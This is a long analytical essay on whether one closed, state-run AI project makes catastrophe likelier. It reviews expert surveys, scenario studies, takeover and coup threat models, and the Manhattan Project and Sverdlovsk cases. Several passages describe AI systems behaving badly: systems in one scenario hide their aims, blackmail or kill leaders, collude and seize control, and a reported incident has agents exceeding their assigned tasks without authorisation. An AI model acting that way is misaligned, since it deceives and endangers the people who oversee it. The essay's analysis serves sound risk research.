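# Centralised AI Research, Concentrated Capability and the Risk of Catastrophe

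## The argument and its terms

Centralised AI research means that one organisation, most plausibly a government or a body it controls, does all of the most advanced AI development in a country or bloc. Private companies do that work today, but in 2024 a commission of the US Congress urged a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examined how to make such a project less dangerous, but took no position on whether it should exist.

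According to one argument about AI risk, the most dangerous way to build AI is in a closed institution that faces no market pressure and is the only one with powerful AI, because nobody outside could compete with it, inspect it or defend against it. Many researchers disagree and see more danger in competition between developers. Surveys do not show that experts name the closed project more often than any other scenario.

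The argument depends on how far AI can outperform people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that is far better at it than the best humans. Definitions vary a good deal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, sets AGI lower, at the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence higher, as AI that reliably beats groups of tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on one problem. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) measures AGI against a well-educated adult. These differences would matter in a forecast, but they matter less for the argument about closed projects, most of which depends on the gap between one actor's AI and everybody else's.

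A centralised project is a single organisation that does all frontier AI development in a country or bloc, where "frontier" means the most capable systems of the day. In a non-market regime, an authority funds and directs research by command, without competitors or customers. The two tend to occur together, but either can exist without the other. A licensed monopoly that sells AI to the public is a centralised project, but it has customers and so is not a non-market regime. A government that splits the work among several institutes, each with its own assignment, runs a non-market regime without a centralised project.

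Concentrated capability means that one actor has AI much stronger than anyone else can use. Centralisation is about who does the research rather than who holds the results, and either can occur without the other.

| | Capability concentrated | Capability dispersed |
|---|---|---|
| **Research centralised** | A state laboratory does all of a country's frontier work and keeps the strongest models for itself | A state laboratory does all the work and publishes its models |
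| **Research not centralised** | A private firm pulls far ahead of its rivals and stops selling its best model | Several firms compete, and some let anyone download their models |

The argument is about a state laboratory that keeps its models, so evidence about a private firm with a large lead is relevant to only half of it. A firm could gain such a lead without government involvement. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* describes a feedback loop in which the first developer to automate its own AI research gets better AI researchers and so draws further ahead.

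Today's industry is closest to the case of several competing firms. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reports that virtually all the major Chinese AI companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. But this dispersal is only partial. Hadshar points out that companies already use some models internally that they do not release. The hardware is also much more concentrated than the models, and a published model is of limited use to someone who cannot get the chips to run it at scale. Stead and Hobbs write in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

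### The "One Ring"

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, compares a single leading AI project to the ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner power over the rest of the world and corrupts most of those who hold it. The essay argues that people and organisations behave well partly because others reward them for it and punish them when they do not, and that over time these pressures shape what they want. An actor with enough power no longer faces these pressures. Subordinates keep bad news from it, and people who want power for its own sake try to join it. It also no longer needs customers, and so loses a reason to take some account of what other people prefer.

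Cotton-Barratt also objects to the accumulation of power in itself. Even if a single project were benevolent, everyone else would depend on its continued goodwill. Having three leading projects instead of one would ease much of the concern, because they would compete to sell their services and could punish one another for bad conduct, although they might also collude. Cotton-Barratt is less keen on having a single project license its models to many companies, because the project would remain a single point of control.

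The essay is deliberately one-sided, and Cotton-Barratt grants that decentralised development may make high safety standards harder to maintain. Cotton-Barratt says the account of corruption came from thinking the matter through and questioning language models about the prominent theories. It is a plausible hypothesis that has not yet been tested.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the same image in an April 2026 blog post, which PC Gamer covered in *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*. He blamed the quarrels between AI companies on the ambition to be the one who controls AGI, and proposed sharing the technology widely and keeping democratic institutions in charge of it.

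### The argument step by step

Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. A centralised project has no competitor in its own country or bloc. With the rival developers go most of the outsiders who had both the skill and the motive to examine its systems, so the project escapes outside scrutiny too.
2. If the project does not share its AI, nobody else has AI good enough to resist whoever controls it, or to resist the AI itself.
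3. AI labour replaces the researchers, soldiers and officials whose cooperation the project's leaders would otherwise need.
4. A serious error or abuse inside the project therefore meets no effective resistance.
5. Whoever gains from it can use the lead in capability to stop others from catching up, and the result may become permanent.

A government that merges its country's AI developers ends competition between them, but it leaves everyone else defenceless only if it also decides to withhold the models. Automation is a separate issue, because it reduces the need for human cooperation whether the economy is competitive or run as a state monopoly. In a closed project, however, one leadership controls all the AI systems that replace people.

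Permanence needs the most assumptions. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, considers how the first AGI project might outgrow every other power and become a de facto world government. The outcome depends on how fast AI progress becomes once AI does the research, how long that pace lasts, and how far the project can sustain it without outside suppliers. If progress is fast and lasting and needs little from outside suppliers, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other militaries and block rival efforts. If bottlenecks slow progress, competitors soon catch up and little changes. Forethought thinks nobody can rule out the fast, concentrated case, which is a much weaker claim than expecting it.

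Hadshar adds reasons why such an order might last. A government of AI systems could keep pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator's death, and a sole world power would face no foreign threat. Past dictatorships had neither protection, so their eventual fall is weaker evidence than it seems that this order would fall too.

Forethought's note also argues that a private project is easier to stop than a state one, because the firm's government starts with far more force, can watch what the firm does and can take it over. Other countries would have to restrain a state project by threatening war or cutting off parts for chipmaking. The note still concludes that if the first project really might become a world government, a government-led project is preferable to a private one, and a coalition of democracies is preferable to a single state. Its reason is that corporate governance was not designed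 to hold political power. Someone can therefore accept most of the premises and still want the research centralised.

### The four checks

The premises describe the loss of four checks: competition, outside scrutiny, distributed defence and the need for human cooperation. All four have familiar counterparts outside AI, and losing any one of them does harm only under certain conditions.

Competition gives AI companies a reason to serve customers well, because customers can leave. Genewein and colleagues cite two estimates of how fast the price of reaching a fixed score on standard tests has fallen since 2023, one of five- to tenfold a year and the other averaging thirteenfold a year. Part of the fall comes from sellers undercutting one another, and part from better hardware and algorithms. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) predicts that a single project would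 give the public worse access, since it would lack this incentive. A government could order the project to let many companies sell its models, but that would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and a later leadership could reverse it.

Losing competition matters only if competition was pushing developers to meet outsiders' needs, including safety. It does this only when buyers want safe systems and can tell them from unsafe ones. Where buyers cannot tell, competition may mostly speed up development, and a country that gives it up loses little protection.

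Crash tests subject cars to outside scrutiny. An independent laboratory drives a car into a barrier and publishes the result. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's statement of its plans, lists crash testing, seatbelts and traffic laws among the systems that made cars fit for general use. Outside scrutiny of AI requires people who don't work for the developer, understand the technology and have a reason to look for faults. Rival projects employ many of these people. Forethought therefore thinks a single project could more easily build a secret loyalty into an AI system without anyone noticing. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve one person or group.

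This matters if insiders would miss the fault or conceal it, and if no inspector with real access replaces the rivals. A state inspectorate might replace them, but it would have to judge systems stronger than any it could run itself, unless the project lent it the models it was inspecting.

Distributed defence is protection that comes from many actors having AI good enough to resist an attacker. Software security already works somewhat like this, in that people find a flaw, the maintainers write a fix, and users install it. Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI project in which AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, and drafted the repairs. Each flaw could have given someone with limited access to a machine more control over it than they should have. A single actor who kept the flaws secret could use them to attack other people's machines.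 Altman (2026) makes a similar case about disease in *Our principles*, where models that help to create a new pathogen would require countermeasures across society.

The condition is that defenders with comparable tools can hold attackers off. It may well be true of software, where one repair protects every machine that installs it, and false of engineered pathogens. If attack has the advantage, wide access arms the attackers and concentration is the safer state. Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, an essay for OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, shares the worry about concentrated power but rejects the most radical decentralisation, because a world in which any malicious person can easily harm millions has not found the right balance either. (OpenAI makes its living by selling AI to as many people as possible. Its staff's case for wide access deserves a hearing on its reasons, and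 no extra credit for its source.)

Large undertakings need human cooperation, so when warehouse workers strike, parcels stop moving. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. Anyone who directs so many people must persuade them that the work is good or at least acceptable. Ball applies the point to the state, which has always relied on willing soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers. If machines do the fighting and the administration, and data centres supply the revenue, a government can do without that consent, and strikes and uprisings lose their force.

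For this to happen, AI must obey, and it must take over physical work as well as office work, especially the use of force. AGI as defined above would not be enough without sufficiently capable robots and weapons. Long before machines replace workers, secrecy can also weaken the check that a large workforce provides, because people who do not know what they are building have little reason to refuse.

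### Two different harms

Writers use the argument to warn of both takeover by AI and takeover by the humans who control it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists these as separate challenges.

Loss of control is an outcome in which AI systems act against their developers' intent and nobody can stop them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it more broadly, to include cases where people passively hand over control. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters. Economic dominance could also concentrate power without a coup. Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only if AI gives a few actors enough power to severely disempower most people and the result "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed", so a coup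 that collapsed within a year would not qualify.

The checks work differently against these harms. When a project loses control of its AI, its leaders are among the victims and would probably welcome a warning from outside. In a coup, some of the leaders are culprits, so a reporting line that ends with the director is useless. A coup also requires AI that obeys, whereas loss of control involves AI that does not. Hadshar notes that fear of disobedient AI could make power-seeking people less willing to attempt a coup with it. Evidence that AI is hard to control therefore strengthens the case for worrying about loss of control and somewhat weakens the case for worrying about a coup.

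Evidence on loss of control is still thin, but it has been changing. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no immediate risk from the systems of the time, and too little evidence to determine how their behaviour would scale. By August the Singapore Consensus described highly autonomous, goal-directed systems as an imminent concern. The same month, Ball cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks and built on one another's discoveries without their operators' authorisation. None of this evidence depends on the number of developers.

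### The rival claim

The main rival claim is that competition itself causes the catastrophe through race dynamics, the pressure on developers to cut safety work in order to finish first. Hadshar, who regards concentrated power as among the world's most pressing problems, accepts that a sole developer would have no competitive reason to skimp on safety. Altman and Pachocki want power spread widely, but they call the incentives of commercial and national competition hard to escape. They favour an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary.

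Forethought's study of a single Western project weighs the two dangers against each other and finds it very unclear whether centralising would do good or harm. Forethought's tentative guess is that it would do harm, because it would concentrate power. Much depends on where the pressure to race comes from, since a merger of American developers would leave China in the race and might prompt it to speed up. Much also depends on whether regulation could restrain several competing firms. If it could, a country could slow development without merging them.

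## How often experts name this scenario

Nobody appears to have counted how often experts name a closed, centralised project as the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe. Calling it the most cited scenario could mean that writers mention it most, that experts expect it to do the most harm, or that experts think it the most probable, and the evidence on each is different. Writers seem to mention rogue AI more often, regardless of who built it. In a 2022 survey, experts thought AI was unlikely to be confined to one laboratory or government programme, but expected a large impact if it were. In late 2025, a bigger panel put concentrated power among the gravest AI risks, about level with competitive races.

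### How often writers mention it

The source closest to a direct answer is AI Impacts' wiki page *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, last edited in July 2024. Its editors judge that the most discussed extinction scenario appears to be one in which malign AI agents control the future. In this scenario, AI systems with goals of their own outperform people at strategic decisions, gain power, and use it for ends that people would not want. The scenario does not depend on whether a closed state laboratory or half a dozen competing firms built the systems. The editors treat separately the case in which AI empowers people with bad aims, and find that the arguments for it raise its probability, though "not massively". These are the editors' impressions of the debate and are not based on a count.

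Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the academic literature more systematically. They searched two large databases of journal articles in September 2024 and narrowed 233 results to 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found plenty of speculation about machines that outrun human control, but little about infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Papers on the dangers of a closed project would have had to discuss who owns the computers and who gives the orders, so the finding counts against the claim, though not heavily. The search terms included "rogue AI" and variants of "uncontrollable AI", which favoured papers about machines that escape control. The review also left out blogs, books and commentaries, which dominate the debate according to earlier work that Bareis and colleagues cite.

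A proper count would need to include those publications and apply a rule for what qualifies as naming the scenario. *AI 2027*, a widely read story in which a developer loses control of its AI inside a closed project, includes the secrecy but begins with a private company. An essay that warns of "concentrated power" may be about five rich firms. The closed project could rank near the top of the list under a loose rule or near the bottom under a strict one.

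Even a good count of how often experts name this scenario would be weak evidence of how dangerous it is. People return to a scenario because it is vivid, or because a famous book has made it a shared example to argue about. A 2020 survey shows that the attention a scenario gets can differ widely from how likely people think it is.

### The surveys of 2020 and 2022

In August 2020, 75 of 135 invited researchers in AI safety and governance answered an online survey. They assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated the probability that each of five scenarios was the cause. In the first, a single AI system quickly became capable of dominating the world. In the second, many AI systems sought influence until humans lost theirs. In the third, AI systems pursued goals that are easy to measure instead of what people want. The last two were deliberate misuse of AI and a war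 that AI made worse.

The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. But respondents disagreed widely. Each of the five got 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 96% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least one of them. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

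Takeover by a single system had received far more scrutiny than the other four scenarios, but respondents thought it no more likely, and 69% had lowered their estimate of its likelihood since entering the field. These results are the clearest evidence that experts do not necessarily consider the most discussed scenario the most likely.

The survey doesn't show how experts would rank the closed project, because none of its five scenarios describes one. Takeover by a single system requires something like concentrated capability, but a private firm could build that system. The misuse scenario includes misuse by a terrorist cell as well as by a head of government.

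Two years later, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, asked about centralisation directly. They divided the future of AI into 14 questions, such as how fast it will advance and who will get there first, and listed 47 possible answers, which they called conditions. They looked for respondents at universities, AI companies and existential-risk organisations, on AI safety forums, and among defence and intelligence researchers. Each respondent rated every condition separately. They received 79 completed surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, meaning the effect on society and security if the condition came about. Some people told them the impact questions were hard to answer.

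One of the 14 questions was how widely advanced AI will spread. Its "centralised" answer was a system "discovered by and confined to one lab or government program". The table gives the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the three answers to this question, along with some others that bear on the argument.

| Condition | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised: one laboratory or government programme has the system | 0.75 | 0.38 |
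| Multipolar: leading companies in several countries are at parity | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Decentralised: anyone can get the system through open-source networks | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Countries are in an AI arms race | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| A national government is first to develop advanced AI | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| A company, non-profit or university is first | 0.77 | 0.70 |

Centralised AI scored highest of the three on impact and lowest on likelihood. Of the 47 conditions, eight scored higher on impact and five scored lower on likelihood. Kilian and colleagues say that fewer people than in earlier surveys seemed to believe that a single institution would discover and control advanced AI.

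An arms race scores higher than centralisation on both impact and likelihood. Multiplying the two scores, a crude way to combine them, gives about 0.29 for centralised AI, 0.37 for multipolar AI and 0.58 for an arms race. These products should not carry much weight, because the likelihood scores are not true probabilities. The scores for the three ways AI might spread add up to 1.53, but the probabilities of three alternatives could not add up to more than 1.

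The scores for who develops advanced AI first are more awkward for the argument. The definition of a national government's AI included a national programme, a military programme and the nationalisation of private companies, which is close to the kind of developer that would be most dangerous according to the argument. Respondents gave it about half the impact of a company or university. The wording may partly explain this, since respondents rated "overall impact" rather than harm, and a very beneficial change also has a large impact. But international cooperation scored only 0.13, which suggests that most people took a high score to mean a bad outcome. A better defence of the argument is that respondents rated the conditions one at a time, so nobody scored a government that develops advanced AI and is also the only one to have it.

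The study's "Emergence" scenario comes close to this. Kilian and colleagues averaged the scores of pairs of conditions, used an algorithm to sort the resulting 1,120 pairs into four clusters, and wrote up each cluster as a possible future. Emergence has the gravest consequences of the four. In it, countries in an arms race treat AI as a strategic asset. Only major companies and special government programmes can afford to develop it, and they keep the work compartmentalised. Some companies cooperate with the military, and governments nationalise others. At some point before 2042, in a non-Western state, a much more efficient use of existing hardware produces a sudden leap in capability, and the resulting AI may seek power for itself. Kilian and colleagues rate this future as somewhat unlikely, with a very high impact.

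The algorithm behind "Emergence" grouped conditions with similar scores, so centralisation and the arms race ended up in the same story largely because respondents had rated both as high-impact. The survey did not ask whether either one causes the other, so "Emergence" is not a finding that secrecy and centralisation lead to disaster. The story also includes a sudden leap in capability, which had the highest impact score of all (0.88), so readers cannot tell from it how much of the danger comes from centralisation.

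The survey is also dated. Its respondents thought AI probably would not be able to do most human cognitive tasks within twenty years, which looks very cautious given the progress since then.

### The Delphi study of 2025

The best current evidence comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026), which consulted 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the experts consulted, 214 completed all three rounds. According to MIT's companion page, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included risk specialists from banks and other large companies, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, professors, and government policymakers.

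The study covered 24 risks. Experts rated only those they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people contributed to each estimate. For each risk, they distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the same scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations would carry on as they were, and then assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

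| Risk | Catastrophic by 2030 if practices do not change (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that could cause mass harm through skills such as deception, hacking or copying itself, whether from misuse, misaligned goals or malfunction. "Competitive dynamics" is the race between developers or states.

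The intervals for power centralisation and competitive dynamics overlap almost completely, and their average severity was nearly the same, at 3.47 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. The study therefore does not show that experts fear either one more than the other.

With mitigations, however, the estimate for competitive dynamics falls by about 10 points and the one for power centralisation by 7. Their starting levels do not explain this difference, because competitive dynamics started lower and, as Saeri and colleagues point out, a risk that starts higher has more room to fall. Perhaps the experts believe that governments can restrain a race more easily than they can break up a concentration of power. One of them called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are also the best placed to profit from it. If that is right,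 a government that merged its developers to end a race would be replacing one problem with another that is harder to solve. These estimates would be a weak basis for policy, though, because different experts rated the two risks, and each had to imagine what the mitigations would be.

The 18% figure also covers much more than closed projects. The study defines power centralisation as AI-driven concentration of power and resources in certain groups, which leads to unequal benefits and a less equal society. Five competing companies that grew rich while everybody else grew poorer would fit, though they would still have rivals and customers. The definition also leaves out much of what could go wrong in a closed project. If an AI escaped from a secret state laboratory, experts might well count it under dangerous capabilities or under misalignment, a separate risk in the study. A national project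 that cut corners to beat a foreign one would belong under competitive dynamics, which includes races between "state-like actors". The probability of catastrophe from a closed project could therefore be higher or lower than 18%.

The threshold for catastrophe is also a problem, because both a $100 billion financial loss and a permanent authoritarian regime reach it. Saeri and colleagues concede that such a regime might belong with outcomes that kill more than 100 million people. The scale gives no extra weight to permanence, which some people may consider the worst feature of the closed project.

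In one of the study's questions, all participants, whatever their expertise, chose the three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. This comes closer to asking which risks experts would name. Weapons and cyberattacks came first at 26.8%, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%, large-scale disinformation at 22.1%, and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality at 21.6% each. If participants had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have got 12.5%, so power centralisation was chosen almost twice as often as expected by chance. Still, more than three quarters of the experts left it out. Rankings by concern and severity could also differ within the study, as overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern and twentieth by severity.

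Participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward, and 79% were from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which such specialists gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting did. This tendency probably inflates all the percentages. It would change the ranking of the risks only if some groups of specialists exaggerate more than others, which is possible because each risk had its own group of raters. Power centralisation was among the risks on which the experts disagreed most, because there are no comparable historical cases from which to estimate a probability.

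### Scenario studies that vary centralisation

Scenario writers have to decide how centralisation interacts with secrecy, racing and speed, which surveys that rate risks one by one cannot show. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* (2025) varies whether AI speeds up its own development and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop it. It describes five futures, "Plateau", "Big AI", "Diplomacy", "Arms race" and "Take-off", each with two endings.

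The closed state project appears in "Arms race". In 2026 the American president secretly brings the three leading AI companies together in government data centres cut off from outside networks, and only about 200 people are told the truth. China soon finds out, merges its own AI companies into a state consortium and stops publishing their models. The next year it steals the American models. Safety, once a central concern, gives way to urgency. In one ending the two countries go to war over Taiwan, and automated command systems strike back within seconds. In the other, a nuclear standoff leads to a fragile truce, which foreign auditors try to verify.

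Of the four checks, competition between American companies is gone, and so is most outside scrutiny, because Congress holds hearings but learns very little. The need for human cooperation is weaker, because AI writes the software and plans the operations that officers approve. The only distributed defence left is a rival state with comparable AI. That state prevents American domination in the second ending, but the rivalry starts the war in the first. AI does not take over in either ending, and no small group seizes power.

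AI does take over in one ending of "Take-off", where development is competitive. Washington and Beijing support private champions instead of running state projects, and anyone can use powerful open-weight models. Most of the advanced systems turn out to have hidden their real aims. In 2032 they kill or blackmail political and business leaders, negotiate with one another, and build a joint successor that takes control of the world. Many competing actors have strong AI, but this does not protect them because most of it is misaligned. Distributed defence therefore depends on whether defenders can trust their own systems, as well as on the balance between attack and defence. Outside scrutiny is missing here too. The leading American company keeps its best models to itself for long periods, sidelines employees who raise doubts, and ignores a rival's warnings.

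These stories show only what their writers find plausible. "Take-off" has a second ending in which people live in prosperity under AI stewardship. Centre for Future Generations staff designed the set to be useful to policymakers, and a useful set needs contrast. Britain's Government Office for Science similarly combined six major uncertainties into five contrasting futures for its *AI Scenarios 2030*. Counting how many scenario collections include a closed project would therefore mostly measure the writers' wish for variety.

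Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, go further and rate the four futures they describe. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, and regard loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. In the first future, countries build the means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere and eventually use them. In the second, the US government runs a national project that races for unilateral control over AI worldwide. In the third, private companies keep developing AI under light regulation. In the fourth, countries restrain one another's AI development by threatening sabotage.

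| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship. The national project is the only trajectory rated high for lock-in, and the only one with three high ratings. Compared with light regulation, it lowers the risk of misuse, because fewer people can get powerful models, but raises the risks of war and lock-in. The risk of losing control is high in both cases. A central authority could impose safeguards on all the work at once, but the national project is in a race with China.

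These are the judgements of two researchers, and the ratings depend partly on how they define the trajectories. A single project that did not seek control over everybody else's AI might deserve lower ratings for war and lock-in. Barnett and Scher do not oppose all central control. The halt they favour would need international monitoring and enforcement, and they accept that a government might abuse those powers for authoritarian ends. They leave open whether a single international laboratory, modelled on the physics centre CERN, should continue the work once a halt is in place.

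## Two secret state weapons programmes

No closed state project has yet built advanced AI, so the nearest historical evidence comes from weapons programmes that governments ran by command and in secret. The United States built the atomic bomb this way, without the accident its scientists feared most. In the Soviet Union, an army laboratory leaked anthrax over a large city in 1979, killing at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat for more than a decade. These cases are good evidence that secrecy delays the correction of mistakes, but much weaker evidence that a closed project is more dangerous than a commercial one.

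### How the Manhattan Project avoided scrutiny

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in the three years from September 1942. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) puts American spending on the bomb at $1.83 billion by the end of August 1945, about nine days' worth of the country's war spending. Companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide ran the factories under contract, with the government as their only customer.

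Most members of Congress funded the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was. In 1944 Congress authorised $800 million for it through what Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* calls an innocuous clause. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945), the army general in charge of the project, names seven members who knew its general purpose.

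*Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) describes how the War Department handled inquiries from Congress about the atomic bomb project. Patterson, the under-secretary of war, told a House subcommittee in closed session how much the project had spent but declined to answer several other questions. When a Senate committee under Harry Truman wanted to visit the plutonium plant in Washington State, the department refused. One congressman, Albert Engel, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told him and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project himself, then recommended giving Engel rough figures for land, housing and roads to satisfy him for the time being. The secrecy was meant to keep the project hidden from Germany, but it also prevented a domestic argument about it. According to *Origins of the nuclear black budget* (2011), Vannevar Bush, the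 government's chief science administrator, feared that any appropriations committee would dismiss the bomb as science fiction.

A short chain of command took the place of Congress. President Roosevelt relied on a policy group of five, which included the vice-president and the secretary of war. Below this group, a committee of two scientists and two officers planned military policy, and Groves carried it out. Groves also kept the only file of reports to the president, because each one came back to him after Roosevelt read it.

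Groves applied the same principle to the workforce, telling people only what their own jobs required. Many learned what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Most of the scientists wanted free discussion. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* describes a memo in which Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, sought a compromise.

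The secrecy worked better against Congress than against foreign spies. Soviet agents obtained perhaps 10,000 pages of material, and Ord cites estimates that this saved the Soviet programme one to two years. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, so the American monopoly lasted four years. Concentrated capability did not become permanent, but the bomb is a poor guide to whether it would with AI, because a bomb cannot occupy a country or design its own successor.

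### Checking whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller noticed that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything before it on Earth. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Their fusion would release more heat, which would fuse the nitrogen nearby, and the reaction might spread around the world. Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

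A nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere only if fusion heated the air faster than the hot air lost energy as radiation. If the losses are always greater, the reaction dies out. The physicists made assumptions that exaggerated the danger, such as a very high chance that colliding nitrogen nuclei would react, and the losses were still greater. Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds their physics convincing, but points out that Teller and his colleagues could not rule out some more complicated way of burning and wanted further work.

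The decision process was less reassuring than the physics. Compton reportedly told an interviewer years later that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent could find no calculation that might have produced this figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made it up and that it was far too high. Kent objects that a few scientists decided for everyone else how much risk was acceptable.

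Ord adds that nobody outside the project reviewed the work, and that its authors wanted the bomb to go ahead. In 1954 the same laboratory badly misjudged a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) gives the predicted yield as 4 to 8 megatons and the actual yield as 15. The designers had assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing, but it supplied much of the energy. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Castle Bravo team was predicting a yield, whereas the earlier team was looking for a safe upper limit. But being deliberately pessimistic about the reactions a team has listed does not help if it has left one out, and outside reviewers are useful for finding such omissions.

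Compton also avoided review when he expected it to go against him. In 1942 he approved the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under the stands of a football field at the University of Chicago. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that he did not tell the university's president because he thought the president would have had to say no.

### Who decided to use the bomb

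Roosevelt wanted the scientists kept out of policy, and in 1941 Bush told them not to discuss policy matters. In 1945 the government set up an Interim Committee of senior officials to advise on the bomb, with a panel of four leading project scientists. The Nuclear Museum says the panel was partly meant to appease scientists who were unhappy about military use. A group at Chicago proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited area first. The panel disagreed, and on 21 June the committee recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. In July, Leo Szilard and 69 others at the project signed a petition asking Truman, by then president, to give Japan a chance to surrender on known terms, but it never reached him.

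Ord follows the usual account, in which Truman decided to use the bomb. According to Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, the historian Alex Wellerstein disputes this in *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), arguing that Truman took no part in the decision. Publishers Weekly reports in its review of the book that Truman wrote in his journal that the target would be military personnel. If Wellerstein is right, the secrecy that had kept Truman out of the plants as a senator also left him poorly informed as president about what they had produced.

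Two of the four checks were clearly missing. The project had no domestic competitor, and internal review had replaced outside scrutiny. Distributed defence was missing too, in that Japan had no comparable weapon to deter an attack. The project did need human cooperation, from its huge workforce and from a few scientists it could hardly have replaced. It kept that cooperation partly by not telling most workers what they were building. Many of the scientists who did know feared that Germany would build the bomb first. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 after concluding that Germany would not.

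It is hard to say how much difference the missing checks made. In March 1945 a single American air raid with conventional bombs killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo, and Congress knew it was paying for bombers. A better-informed Congress might also have approved of the bombing of Hiroshima. The Americans also believed they were in a race with Germany. They did not know that Germany had given up its attempt to build a bomb in 1942, and in 1943 fear of German radioactive poisons led them to start designing radioactive poisons of their own. Closed research and race dynamics were both at work, and we cannot separate their effects from this case alone.

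### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop or stockpile germs as weapons, but continued to develop them. It gave part of the work to Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines, while the army kept its own laboratories. The treaty did not require routine inspections.

One of the army's laboratories was in Compound 19 in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people now called Yekaterinburg. On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from it and drifted south across the city. People began to fall ill two days later, but local doctors did not confirm anthrax until 11 April. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that the military told nobody what the outbreak was, not even the local health authorities, who might have saved more lives if they had known.

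The dates of death support this. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) lists 62 victims with known dates of death, 41 of whom died after 11 April. Spores can stay in the lungs for weeks before they cause disease, and many of the 41 were still healthy when the doctors made their diagnosis. A warning on the first day would have given the city time to hand out antibiotics to everyone downwind.

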